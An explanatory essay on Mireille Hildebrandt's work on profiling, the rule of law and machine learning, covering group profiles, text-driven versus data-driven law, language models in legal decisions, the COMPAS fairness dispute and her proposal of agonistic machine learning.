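# Mireille Hildebrandt on smart technologies, machine learning and the end of law

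## What is profiling, and why did it lead a lawyer to study machine learning?

Mireille Hildebrandt (born 1958) is a Dutch lawyer and legal philosopher who studies what happens to law when computers predict how people will behave. She argues that modern law depends on written and printed text, and that systems which act on predictions may not support the protection such law gives. She makes this argument mainly in her 2015 book *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law*, which followed a decade of work on profiling. Profiling means inferring people's characteristics or likely behaviour from patterns in data, and applying those inferences to individuals.

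Hildebrandt worked on criminal law before she turned to computers. According to bepress' *About Mireille Hildebrandt*, she began in cultural anthropology, took a law degree at Leiden and wrote a doctoral thesis in Rotterdam on the philosophy of criminal law, using legal history and anthropology to examine punishment. She was later based in the research group on Law, Science, Technology and Society (LSTS) at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), as research professor on "Interfacing Law and Technology" (LSTS, *Mireille Hildebrandt*). She also held a part-time chair in the computer science institute of Radboud University in Nijmegen, where she taught law to master's students from 2011 to 2019 and retired on 1 July 2024 (Radboud University, *Hildebrandt to be Professor Emerita from July 2024*). In September 2026, Baijens (2026) presented an interview with her as professor emerita in *Mireille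 Hildebrandt over recht, de rechtstaat, kunstmatige intelligentie en ethiek*.

LSTS, part of VUB's law faculty, specialises in privacy and data protection. Serge Gutwirth founded it in November 2003 and, as FIDIS's *Vrije Universiteit Brussel, Belgium* explains, brought in philosophers of science, logicians and mathematicians alongside the lawyers. Hildebrandt and Gloria González Fuster led it together from 2019 to February 2024, according to LSTS's *About us*. In its early years the group took part in FIDIS, an EU-funded research network on identity in the information society, where Hildebrandt ran the work on profiling.

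Her Radboud chair was titled "Smart Environments, Data Protection and the Rule of Law". The rule of law means that law binds everyone, including the government, and that people can enforce it before an independent court. Hildebrandt stresses the paradox that the state lends its authority to judges who may rule against it. Data protection in the EU now rests mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018. It sets conditions on the use of information about identifiable people and gives those people rights, such as the right to a copy of their data. Hildebrandt wrote her early work while its predecessor, the Data Protection Directive of 1995, was in force.

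### How recorded data become a profile

In 2008 Hildebrandt and Gutwirth published *Profiling the European Citizen*, a collection of 17 chapters, most of them with a reply by specialists from another discipline. According to Wright's (2009) review, also titled *Profiling the European Citizen*, her definition of profiling in the book covers both finding correlations in data, which can identify and describe a person or a group, and applying the resulting profile to someone. Her earlier definition, in *Descriptive analysis and inventory of profiling practices*, a 2005 report for FIDIS, also includes the purpose of profiling, which is to assess risks and opportunities for whoever uses the data. She warned that if that party's interests differ from those of the person profiled, the interests of whoever pays for the process may well come first.

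A case from another chapter of that report, FIDIS's *Descriptive analysis and inventory of profiling practices*, illustrates the steps with a bank that looks for money laundering. The bank first records transactions. This turns an event in someone's life into a machine-readable entry and loses whatever the system does not record. The bank then links all the entries that belong to one client, and data-mining software searches the linked records for patterns, for instance that A occurs in 93% of the cases in which B occurs. Analysts test whether a pattern picks out suspicious transactions, interpret it in the light of the legal reporting thresholds, and decide whether to report the client. New transactions show whether the pattern still holds. People's incentives shape the outcome as much as the software does. Since 2002 British law has made failing to report a suspicion punishable by imprisonment,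 so a bank has good reason to report too many clients.

Much of the data-mining step is now called machine learning. A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A learning procedure goes through many past cases with known results, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers are close to those results. The model can then estimate the result for a new case.

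Some models are easier for people to understand than others. A decision tree is a chain of plain rules, such as the FIDIS report's example of sending no insurance brochure to anyone who earns less than €5,000 a year. The rule is crude, since it excludes someone who earns €4,999, but anyone can see it and object. A neural network, the design behind today's chatbots, stores what it has learned as numerical weights and produces results without explicit reasoning.

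Hildebrandt (2006) argued in *Profiling* that the privacy debate had focused on data when it should have focused on the knowledge that profilers draw from data. Social scientists traditionally start with a hypothesis about causes or reasons and test it on a sample. In data mining, by contrast, the hypothesis can emerge from the records themselves, and the user often wants only a prediction. Genetic profiling, for example, can link a gene to a disease while the causal chain between them remains almost unknown. A correlation can be accurate without anyone knowing why it holds, which makes a decision based on it hard to dispute.

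### True of the group, false of the member

An individual profile, which Hildebrandt calls a personalised profile, describes one person using that person's own records. Typing rhythm can be enough to recognise someone each time she goes online, even if nobody knows her name. A group profile describes a category of people, who need not be connected to one another. They may all be left-handed, or live in the same postal district, and not know that anyone has grouped them.

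In FIDIS's report, the philosopher Anton Vedder distinguished two kinds of group profile. In a distributive profile, every member of the group has the attribute, as all bachelors are unmarried. A non-distributive profile gives an average or a probability for the group, which may not hold for a particular member. The two can be hard to tell apart from their wording. If each member of a group has a 30% chance of dying before 30, the profile is distributive. If 30% is only the group's average, the profile is non-distributive, and some members may have almost no risk while others have a very high one.

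In a hypothetical example, a lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers who share a postal district, a type of phone contract and a habit of shopping late at night. Of these, 800 repaid their loans late. Anna shares all three traits and applies for a loan. She has always paid on time, but the lender's model does not use applicants' repayment history. The lender refuses her because 80% of the past borrowers with those traits repaid late.

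The figure is correct for the group but a poor guide to Anna. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 borrowers had a spotless record on earlier loans, as she does, and that only five of those 100 paid late. In the same database, the rate of late payment is then 80% for people with Anna's postal district, phone contract and shopping hours, but 5% for those who also have a clean record. The mistake is to apply the group's rate to one member without further information, which Hildebrandt warned against in 2006. Her example was a group of people with blue eyes and red hair who had an 88% probability of a certain skin disease. The risk for any one of them still depends on age, sunlight and diet.

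The lender may still be content, because refusing the whole group lets it avoid 800 late payers while losing 200 reliable ones. It will also not easily discover its errors, because people it refuses never build up a repayment record with it. The profile solves a problem for the lender but creates one for Anna. In the interview that Baijens presented, Hildebrandt proposes asking which problems any innovation solves, leaves unsolved and creates, and for whom in each case.

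Suppose Anna uses her right to inspect her data. She receives her address, her phone contract, her purchases and her clean repayment record. All of it is accurate, so she has nothing to correct. None of it includes the 80%, because the lender worked that out from other people's records. Wright notes that Hildebrandt calls this indirect profiling, and that it may leave a gap in the law, since data protection law applies to a person's own data. If the lender made the other people's records anonymous before mining them, data protection law did not cover the mining. Once the lender puts a credit score beside Anna's name, the score becomes her personal data. But she cannot learn from a score of "high risk" which group she was put in, or that a different grouping would have put her at 5%.

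Giving each person more control over her own data would not help much either. As Vedder pointed out, often only those who defined a group can tell who is in it, and when some people withdraw or change their data, the profile changes for everyone else. A trivial attribute can also stand in for a sensitive one, so a lender or employer can discriminate without it showing.

### The case for a right to know

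By 2008 Hildebrandt had concluded that people needed a right to know the profiles that others might apply to them, in addition to rights over their data. Her reason was autonomy. People act mostly from habit, she argued, but they can bring a habit to mind, judge it and change it, which they cannot do with a pattern that only someone else knows. She imagined a shopper whose online behaviour indicates a 67% chance that she is a smoker about to quit. A second profile predicts that free cigarettes with her groceries, together with news items linking smoking to a lower risk of dementia, will bring the chance that she carries on smoking to 80%. A tobacco company could act on this without lying to her or forcing her, as long as she did not know about the profiles.

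Article 15 of the 1995 directive gave people a right not to be subject to decisions that seriously affected them and were based solely on automated processing. Hildebrandt found four weaknesses in this rule. Following the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, she expected such decisions to continue wherever nobody invoked the right. Contracts and statutes could create exceptions. A routine human step took a decision outside the rule. And people who did not know of a decision could not object to it. Trade secrets and intellectual property also made it harder for people who did know to see the profile. The GDPR has since replaced this rule with a revised one.

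Hildebrandt needed computer scientists because a legal right to see profiles is useless if no system can show them. She called for "transparency enhancing technologies", tools that would let people find out what others were likely to infer about them. A personal digital assistant might, for example, exchange information with the surrounding systems and warn its owner which profiles she was about to trigger. Hildebrandt called this counter-profiling. Lawyers also had to understand the techniques themselves because, as FIDIS argued, the choice of technique helps determine which profiles result. Hildebrandt saw two difficulties with her remedy. Explanations could overwhelm people with detail, and some profiling systems would become so complex that even their designers could not understand them.

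Bert-Jaap Koops, a scholar of law and technology, replied to some of this work in the 2008 book and was not convinced. He likened attempts to control large-scale data collection to banging one's head against a brick wall, Wright reports, and asked for good examples and figures to show that profiling does serious harm. Koops was more concerned with fair judgement and equal treatment than with privacy. In texts published by FIDIS, he also doubted that profiling affects a person's sense of self, and Hildebrandt and her co-authors answered that they did not consider profiling good or bad in itself.

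Anna's case supports Koops, because her complaint is that the lender judged her unfairly. Vedder too thought that non-distributive profiles raise questions of fairness that traditional privacy rules do not cover. The smoker is harder to fit into Koops's account, though she is imaginary and he had asked for evidence. The company can use what it knows to steer her without treating her worse than other customers, and a ban on discrimination offers little protection against that.

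### Ten years later

*Being Profiled* (Bayamlıoğlu, Baraliuc and colleagues, 2018) marked the book's tenth anniversary with short new essays on the same questions. Hildebrandt, one of the four editors, wrote the opening piece. She observed that earlier machines could only apply the rules people gave them, while the new ones learn from experience and adapt to tiny changes in their data. She also reversed Descartes with the phrase *cogitas ergo sum*, "you think, therefore I am", which was already the title of a chapter in the 2008 book. It expresses her view that people become who they are partly through what others expect of them. Machine-made profiles now serve as such expectations too, and people will have to guess what they are.

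The most noticeable shift concerns transparency, the remedy of 2008. Vedder's title begins "Why data protection and transparency are not enough", and the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman called his contribution "Transparency is the perfect cover-up (if the sun does not shine)". In her own chapter, Hildebrandt addresses a different problem, whether a profile is any good in the first place. She criticises p-hacking, the practice of trying one analysis after another until something looks significant, and proposes preregistration, in which researchers commit to a design before they see the results. In Anna's example, the 80% was taken as fact, but a lender that tries thousands of combinations of attributes will find some that reach 80% by luck, and Anna could inspect such a profile in full without seeing that it was worthless.

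One part of the volume dealt with predictive policing and the presumption of innocence, which returned profiling to criminal law, the field where Hildebrandt had started. Sylvie Delacroix, a legal philosopher, questioned the assumption that most bad decisions come from a poor grasp of data, and defended the value of human fallibility. In the foreword, Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official writing in a personal capacity, cited the GDPR as proof that law can guide technology by imposing duties at the design stage.

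A further collection, *Law and Computing: Conversations with the Work of Mireille Hildebrandt*, had not appeared by early December 2026 but is due from Edinburgh University Press in January 2027, according to the bookseller Wildy's listing. Gutwirth is one of its four editors, and several contributors have worked with Hildebrandt, so it will be sympathetic to her. But its 27 chapters show how far her readership extends beyond data protection lawyers. Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, asks whether regulatory offences are really crimes, and the sociologist Elena Esposito writes about contesting algorithmic decisions. Denis Merigoux and Liane Huttner discuss Catala, a programming language for turning legislation into code, and Kieron O'Hara discusses how to regulate generative AI.

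## Why might smart technologies bring about the end of law?

In *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015), Hildebrandt extended her concern from the people affected by profiling to law itself. If a tobacco company steers a smoker using profiles she has never seen, she has no evidence on which to base a complaint. Hildebrandt argues that if companies and governments come to manage people mostly in this way, legal protection may not survive.

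The "End(s)" in the title of Hildebrandt's *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* refers both to the termination of law as people know it and to the aims of law. Jewell (2016), in a review of the book, lists those aims as justice, legal certainty and effectiveness. Hildebrandt follows the German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch, who held that these aims conflict and that lawyers should live with the conflict. Suppose a tax office tells a woman the wrong deadline and she files her appeal two days late. Legal certainty favours rejecting the appeal, justice favours hearing it, and effectiveness favours whatever brings in the tax at least cost. A judge has to weigh all three, whereas a system that pursued effectiveness alone might enforce every rule perfectly and still end law in Hildebrandt's sense.

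### Machines that anticipate people

The book opens with short stories about Diana, who lives in what Hildebrandt calls the "onlife world". The philosopher Luciano Floridi coined "onlife" to describe a life in which online and offline have merged. Diana's surroundings monitor her behaviour, profile her and adapt to what they predict she will do.

Hildebrandt describes such systems as having "mindless agency". They perceive their environment, act on it and learn from the result, but they have no intentions of their own and don't understand anyone else's. *Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency* (Hildebrandt, 2016) illustrates this with A/B testing. A website owner sends half the visitors to version A of a page and half to version B, which may differ only in the colour of a button. Software measures which version sells more, keeps that version and repeats the process. After many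 rounds, the page closely fits what visitors respond to, though nobody has asked them what they prefer or worked out why one button does better than another. Hildebrandt expected the method to spread to physical surroundings as homes, cars and hospitals went online.

This leads her to distinguish behaviour from action. A click is behaviour, whereas an action means something to the person who performs it, and others can ask them for their reasons. If a system predicts clicks well enough, whoever runs it doesn't need people's reasons and can ignore them.

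Suppose two drivers reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. Each wants to know whether the other will wait, and each knows that the other is wondering the same thing. The sociologists Talcott Parsons and Niklas Luhmann called this mutual guessing double contingency. A priority rule makes the guesses safer because both drivers know what they may expect of each other. Hildebrandt sees modern law as one of the main ways societies stabilize such expectations. Some uncertainty always remains, and she values it because people cannot fully control someone they cannot fully predict.

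A smart system predicts what the driver will do from data on thousands of drivers, including this one, but the driver knows nothing of its predictions. Hildebrandt writes, "We cannot anticipate how they anticipate us".

### What print made possible

To explain why this threatens law in particular, Hildebrandt borrows the term "affordance" from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. Stairs afford climbing to an adult but not to a newborn baby, so an affordance lies in the relation between environment and animal. In *Affordance*, Hildebrandt extends the idea to institutions. She argues that law affords people protection above all, and that this kind of law was made possible by the information and communication infrastructure, the dominant means by which a society shares and stores information.

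In a society without writing, speaker and listener are usually in the same place, so a chief can correct people at once if they misunderstand an order. Writing separates author and reader, and print increases the distance by reaching far more readers than scribes could. After an election, even the legislature that wrote a statute is gone. Readers must work out for themselves what its words mean in situations the author may never have imagined, and they will disagree.

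Hildebrandt traces much of modern law to that disagreement. Readers need arguments for their interpretations, so a profession develops that specialises in making them. Somebody also needs the authority to settle the arguments. Independent courts take this role, because a government that both wrote the rules and had the last word on their meaning would be judge in its own case. Hildebrandt calls this change a move from rule by law, in which the government uses law as its instrument, to the rule of law. She compares it to letting one child cut the cake and the other choose first, since legislators have a reason to word rules fairly if they know that someone else will interpret them.

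Hildebrandt cites two Dutch rulings that show the process applied to decisions made by software. In February 2014 the court of appeal of Arnhem-Leeuwarden held that a decision made entirely by software did not count as a decision by the responsible civil servant. That June, in a similar case and with new information from the public prosecutor's office, the same court held that such a decision did count, because the official was responsible for the system. In both cases the parties could argue about what the law meant, and the court could change its mind.

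Jewell reports that Hildebrandt traces seven hallmarks of modern law to print, including the externalisation of legal norms, law's reach and its complexity. McBride adds large jurisdictions and the idea of equality under the law in *Introduction*, a chapter for COHUBICOL, the research project Hildebrandt led from 2019 to 2024. Externalisation, which matters most to the argument, means that rules exist outside the heads of those who follow them. People find it hard to step back from a rule they know only as a habit, but if they can read it, they can ask whether it is valid and whether it covers their case. In *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*, Hildebrandt calls even the ambiguity of text a feature rather than a bug, because it lets courts adapt old words to new circumstances.

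### What people would lose

A pre-emptive system acts on a prediction about a person before she has acted. She may see a price, a rejection or a rearranged page, but no written rule whose meaning she could dispute. Hildebrandt describes the consequences as threats to particular rights and gives an example of each.

Gait analysis can threaten privacy. If a person's way of walking matches the onset of Parkinson's disease, an employer or insurer who analyses it can turn her away, although she has disclosed nothing and may not know that she is ill. Search engines can threaten identity, because the results they show can shift voters' preferences, so that a voter cannot tell how far her opinion is her own. Pricing can discriminate. An energy supplier that wants to reduce consumption may charge poorer customers more, because a higher price changes their behaviour but not that of the rich.

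In *Freezing the future and scaling the past*, Hildebrandt illustrates the threat to due process with a fraud detection system that stops benefit payments as soon as it flags someone, before any hearing. For the presumption of innocence, she points to proposals to base prison sentences on predicted crimes, of which the convicts are still innocent. She also imagines courts using A/B testing to find the sentence that best improves later behaviour.

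The cases of the job applicant and the energy customer support the thesis better than that of the benefit claimant. The claimant soon notices that her money has stopped, and she can challenge an official decision in court. The applicant and the customer are worse off because they have no reason to suspect that a prediction played any part.

Access to a court may also not be enough. *Computer output always lags behind; law is forward-looking*, Radboud University's interview with Hildebrandt, gives the British Post Office scandal as an example of the harm that computerisation can do. In that scandal, courts wrongly convicted subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting. The defendants had written charges, lawyers and judges, but they lost because they could not show that the computer's accounts were wrong.

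Hildebrandt concludes that nobody can take law's protection for granted once data-driven systems become the dominant infrastructure, but not that this protection must disappear. Her remedy, legal protection by design, would build technology so that people can see and contest its influence.

### Law's mode of existence

In *Law as Information*, and later with the COHUBICOL team, Hildebrandt restated the thesis in terms of a change in law's "mode of existence". She adapted the phrase from the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who described law as a distinctive way of speaking. As McBride explains, Latour treated the materials of law as secondary, while Hildebrandt considers text and print crucial to what law is.

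The restatement depends on the concept of legal effect. When a registrar pronounces a couple married, the words make them married. A marriage broker who talks the same couple into a wedding has influenced them but has not married them. COHUBICOL's *Conclusions* uses this contrast to show that legal effect exists because the right person said the right words under conditions that law itself lays down, and does not follow from physical causes or logic. Even an accurate prediction of what a judge will decide is therefore not a judgment.

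Diver, Duarte and colleagues (2023), in *Research Study on Text-Driven Law*, examined how this protection depends on written language, in order to compare text-driven law with two alternatives. Code-driven law works through executable rules. For example, a parliament might enact a statute both in writing and as a computer program. Data-driven law works through predictions. A court might, for example, reject every application that a model gives less than a 5% chance of success. Text-driven law can be on paper or on a screen, so an emailed judgment is still text-driven.

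If the 5% rule decides the case, the model's output has legal effect. If a registrar only uses the predictions to order the queue, the judges still decide, but cases at the back wait longer, and the law may have changed by the time a judge hears them. COHUBICOL calls this an "effect on legal effect".

In her *Introductory Address* of November 2023, Hildebrandt concluded that law in which computer output has legal effect has no future in constitutional democracies. She was more worried about the indirect influence of such output. She holds that the gap between a rule and its execution protects people, because it is where an independent judge decides what the rule means. In her view, many promoters of legal technology assume instead that the rule of law means closing that gap. On this account, law would end gradually, with judges still signing judgments while software determined more and more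 of their content.

### Is this technological determinism?

An argument that traces courts back to the printing press can be criticized as technological determinism, the view that technology dictates how societies develop. In 2017, the scholars Roger Brownsword, Ryan Calo, Julie Cohen, Ian Kerr and Charles Raab reviewed the book in the journal *Critical Analysis of Law*, which also published a reply by Hildebrandt.

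Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, had already raised the central question in an endorsement of Hildebrandt's *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law*, asking whether ideas of the rule of law are timeless or depend on an infrastructure that people are fast leaving behind. In her review, she applied the idea of affordances to human rights and argued for describing rights themselves in those terms. A written guarantee of privacy would then be incomplete, because the right would also depend on whether people's surroundings let them close a door or switch off a sensor.

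Kerr (2019), in *The Devil Is in the Defaults*, summarised his own review, which concentrates on default settings. Courts and legislators regulate legal defaults, the rules that apply when the parties have agreed nothing else, with the public good in mind. Private companies alone control technological defaults, which most users never change. Kerr therefore wanted legislation to require "privacy by default". He also asked whether smart technologies could ever legitimately displace the rule of law, and strongly implied that they could not. Hildebrandt's warning does not depend on the answer, since she feared that the displacement might happen whether or not it was legitimate.

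Brownsword, a British scholar of law and technology, shares part of Hildebrandt's position. COHUBICOL credits him with the point that a law nobody can disobey is really discipline, management or administration. But *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) widens the subject to a "regulatory environment", which includes technical measures that make an act impossible. Brownsword wants to rebuild the rule of law on a new account of what regulators are responsible for, whereas Hildebrandt starts from what courts and written law already protect.

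In her reply, *Law As an Affordance*, Hildebrandt rejects technological determinism, along with its economic, political and social counterparts. A technology that affords something makes it possible without causing it. COHUBICOL likewise holds that the printing press "merely afforded" the rule of law, which people then had to build and maintain through institutions.

This answers the charge of determinism, but it also weakens the thesis. China had printed books for centuries before Gutenberg, yet no independent court could overrule the emperor. Magna Carta limited the English king's power in 1215, more than two hundred years before Europe had the printing press. Hildebrandt can accept both facts, since print does not guarantee the rule of law and handwriting already separates author from reader. But if the rule of law depended so much on institutions, they might also preserve it under a new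 infrastructure, and governments that weaken courts would be as much of a danger as the infrastructure itself. Hildebrandt has good reason to say that lawyers cannot assume law will survive the change, but she has not shown that it is likely to end.

### When the machine writes the text

The systems in the 2015 book mostly monitored, scored and adjusted. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce contracts, legal memos and arguments. This seems to blur the contrast the book relies on, because a person who receives a written explanation from a machine can read and dispute it. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, these models can engage with legal text "at the level of meaning".

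In *Law as Information*, Hildebrandt wrote that neural networks already did "a pretty good job" of simulating the use of language, and predicted that within ten years most lawyers would depend on machine learning for an overview of statutes, cases and even arguments. She also worried about who would benefit. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined law as a prophecy of what courts will do, and Kerr pointed out that Holmes wanted such prophecies to serve the people subject to the law. Tax and criminal justice authorities were instead using predictions to anticipate those people's behaviour. Chatbots could partly reverse this, since people who cannot afford a lawyer can now use them to explore how a court might see their case and to draft an objection.

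In *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, written after the launch of ChatGPT, McBride denies that the output of language models is legal reasoning. She argues that a language model associates words statistically and that its training data have no hierarchy, so nothing in them marks a constitution as superior to any other text. She also questions reports that GPT-4 had passed the American bar exam and cites the poor results of machine learning systems on analogies, which lawyers use constantly. This part of her argument is much weaker now, because models in 2026 reason far better than GPT-4 did. A defence of text-driven law that relies on what machines cannot do will keep getting weaker as they improve.

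McBride's point that authority in law depends on who is speaking is more convincing. A professor may analyse a case better than the judge does, but the analysis doesn't decide the case because the professor does not hold the office. Likewise, a language model's output has no legal effect, however well the model reasons, unless a legislature gives it that effect.

Language models can influence legal decisions. The Radboud interview mentions a Dutch judge who used ChatGPT to determine the damages in a lawsuit. The judgment had the judge's full authority, although part of its content came from a model. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein discuss scholars, lawyers and judges who favour asking language models to resolve disputes over interpretation in actual cases. According to *Potentials and challenges of large language models* (2025), an article on the use of these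 models in administrative decisions, public authorities are experimenting with them too.

Language models make the threat Hildebrandt describes more acute. A defendant's lawyer knows to ask where a risk score came from, but a chatbot's paragraph looks like legal argument, and the reasons in it may not be what produced the answer. Becker (2026), in *Truth, text, and technology*, sees a deeper threat in language models' disruption of the textual relationship between citizens and institutions than in misinformation. It therefore matters whether an accountable person stands behind the text. A judge who checks a model's draft and adopts its reasons as her own does stand behind it, but one who signs it unread does not.

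Hildebrandt objects in the interview that relying on systems that learn from past data risks "fossilising the law", because courts must respond to new circumstances. She overstates this risk, since a lawyer can give a model a statute passed yesterday and ask for an argument that no court has yet accepted. The risk is greater where a court uses a model to predict the usual outcome and then follows the prediction, because each such judgment becomes evidence for later predictions.

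She has also proposed a stricter test than explanation. In a chapter that The Living Library summarises, she argues that people must be able to contest in court any legally relevant decision that relies on a language model, and that in the long run this requires scientific testing. Researchers would have to state a theory of the real-world patterns that a model's output implies, then look for evidence that could disprove it. In a case like the Dutch one, a litigant could then ask how well the model's figures had matched actual losses in other cases, instead of asking for an explanation of the figures.

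## What is agonistic machine learning, and could it work?

Hildebrandt's stricter test for language models has a precedent in agonistic machine learning, which she proposed in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (2019). The name comes from the Greek *agon*, a contest. Companies and governments that rely on machine learning for their decisions would have to try out, and make room for, other ways of turning the same person or event into data and modelling it. The people affected could challenge their choices. Anna's lender would have to build other models of her besides the one based on her postal district, phone contract and shopping hours, for example one based on her repayment history, and let her argue about which to use.

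### The incomputable self

The proposal rests on a view of what a person is. It draws on the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur's distinction between two sides of personal identity. *Idem*, or sameness, is whatever about Anna persists over time and lets others describe her, such as her name, job and debts. *Ipse* is the first-person perspective from which she lives her life and forms an account of herself.

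The American philosopher George Herbert Mead drew a similar line between "I" and "me". When Anna wonders whether she is reliable, the "I" does the wondering and the "me" is the person she wonders about. She cannot observe the "I", because it becomes a "me" as soon as she looks at it. Other people supply much of the "me". Mead compared this to a ball game, in which a player must grasp what everyone on the field expects of everyone else before she can make a sensible move. Hildebrandt adds that people outside sport play many such games at once, with vague rules that keep changing.

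Helmuth Plessner, a German philosopher, called the human position "ex-centric" because people see themselves partly from outside, through the eyes of others. Hannah Arendt used the word "natality" for the human capacity to begin something new. This capacity starts with birth and continues in adult life, so other people can never be certain what a person will do.

On Hildebrandt's account, a data profile can only describe a "me". She claims that someone could always compute the same person in another way, and that people exercise their agency by finding their way among these versions of themselves. She does not conclude that people have a small hidden core that computers cannot reach while the rest is calculable.

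Hildebrandt uses "incomputable" to discuss a step before computation, when someone turns an event into data. She accepts that this is possible, but like any translation it loses something. She mentions the computer science sense of the word but sets it aside. In that sense, a problem is undecidable if no single algorithm gives the correct yes-or-no answer in every case. The standard example, which came out of Alan Turing's work, is that no program can tell for every other program whether it will ever stop.

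In *Privacy as the Protection of the Incomputable Self*, the slides for a talk, Hildebrandt (2019) illustrated the idea with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a box that viewers can see in two ways. She concluded that "multi-computability" protects the incomputable self. She also criticised differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics so that no individual's data noticeably changes them. It protects Anna's data, but a company can still steer her with patterns it found in other people's data.

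### What a machine needs in order to learn

The technical half of the 2019 article starts from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition, under which a program learns if its performance at a task T, measured by P, improves with experience E. In Mitchell's example, T is playing checkers, P is the percentage of games won and E is practice games against itself. Enni and Assent (2021) explain in *Learning by Design* that developers must formulate all three so that learning reduces to improving a number.

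Choosing T, P and E is easy in checkers, since everyone agrees on the rules and on who has won. A lender has more to decide. T could be to predict late payment or profit, P could count wrong predictions or money lost, and E could include or leave out recession years.

Hildebrandt points out that a checkers program relies on the assumption that a mathematical function links each position on the board to winning or losing. She writes that this assumption is "simply wrong" for human behaviour. That is an overstatement, because a lender can use a model to estimate how often people with a record like Anna's repay without assuming that her record determines what she will do. That frequency can be fairly stable even if every borrower is free to act unpredictably.

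Her claim that no learner is neutral is better supported. Suppose a lender knows only that a borrower who earned €20,000 defaulted and one who earned €40,000 repaid. A rule with a cutoff of €25,000 fits these records, and so does one with a cutoff of €35,000. To classify an applicant who earns €30,000, the learner must already prefer some rules to others. Mitchell called this preference inductive bias, and argued that a learner without it has no rational basis for classifying a new case. Hildebrandt compares it to the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's view that people need some prejudice to begin understanding anything, and can then question that prejudice.

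Developers can be wrong about the bias they have built in. Enni and Assent describe how researchers assumed that image-recognition networks identified objects by shape, until experiments showed a bias towards texture.

P also requires correct answers to compare the predictions with, which developers call the ground truth. Hildebrandt observes that people often dispute the ground truth. Doctors disagree about diagnoses, and survey respondents make mistakes or change their minds. To measure reoffending, some tools count a new arrest, but Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, object that an arrest is not a conviction and that arrest rates often differ between groups. Catalan prisons count only people who return to serve a new sentence. Even then, someone has to check that the new crime was not committed before the first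 sentence.

Accurate records can also produce a misleading model. Hildebrandt cites one meant to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to send to hospital. It performed very well on the data, but it treated asthma, chest pain and recent heart problems as signs of low risk, because hospitals routinely admitted patients with these conditions and the treatment improved their outcomes. Doctors saw immediately that these are signs of high risk. A doctor who followed the model might have sent home the people who most needed care. The doctors caught the mistake because they could read the model's indicators, whereas a deep neural network would probably have given them only a score.

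### Who bears the errors

Hildebrandt's other main example is COMPAS, software that estimates for American courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended within two years, counting both medium and high scores as "higher risk". Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.85% of Black defendants and 23.45% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 27.99% of Black defendants and 47.72% of white defendants as low risk.

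Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that a higher-risk score meant much the same for both groups. In ProPublica's own figures, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with such a score reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified a mistake in ProPublica's data that inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affected the 63% and 59% figures, but had little effect on the error rates ProPublica had criticised.

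ProPublica and Northpointe were using different measures of fairness. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a tool generally cannot satisfy both when one group reoffends more often than the other. She used this equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group who reoffend. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders the tool rates high risk. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders it rates low risk. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.

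Take two groups of 1,000 people and a tool with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in both.

| | Group A (p = 0.5) | Group B (p = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 350 | 210 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 233 | 140 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

A high-risk rating is right 60% of the time in both groups, but people who would never reoffend are more than twice as likely to get one in group A as in group B. If the designer instead required a false positive rate of 20% in both groups and kept the false negative rate at 30%, a high-risk rating would be right 78% of the time in group A and 60% in group B, so the same rating would imply a different likelihood of reoffending in each group.

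Hildebrandt cites Chouldechova but does not make this calculation. It illustrates her point that choosing P also means choosing who bears the errors. It also corrects her explanation of the COMPAS result. She attributes that result to training data in which Black people reoffended more often, but the equation does not include training data. Even if the tool were trained on flawless records, the conflict would remain as long as the groups reoffended at different rates and the tool made mistakes.

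### Opening the choices to argument

The 2019 proposal would make developers defend such choices. They would build alternative models and preregister their designs, which Hildebrandt had already recommended as a safeguard against p-hacking. She follows Jake Hofman, Amit Sharma and Duncan Watts, who would let scientists explore data freely if they report every choice they made, but would require anyone who claims to have confirmed a result to have preregistered the study. Hildebrandt would also give the people who will live with a system a say in its design, partly because they know things the developers do not.

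Some of this is easy to put into practice. Enni and Assent list eight questions for developers to answer in writing, including what the model is meant to achieve and what would count as good examples of the desired behaviour. Someone without technical training could read the answers and object to them.

The word "agonistic" comes from political theory. The Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe holds that democratic politics always involves conflict. According to *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), she wants to turn enemies into adversaries who share democratic principles but disagree about what they mean, and she believes every consensus excludes someone. Carl DiSalvo applied this idea to design and described a condition of "forever looping contestation". Arie Rip, who studies how societies assess new technologies, argued that such conflict helps the parties learn and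 makes the outcome more robust. Hildebrandt would have said "adversarial", but security researchers already used "adversarial machine learning" for something else.

Hildebrandt is closer to Rip than to Mouffe. A lender has its own reasons to listen to objections if they improve its model. But the dispute over COMPAS was also about which errors matter more, and better testing cannot settle that. Mouffe's theory fits such a conflict better, though it gives the lender no incentive to take part.

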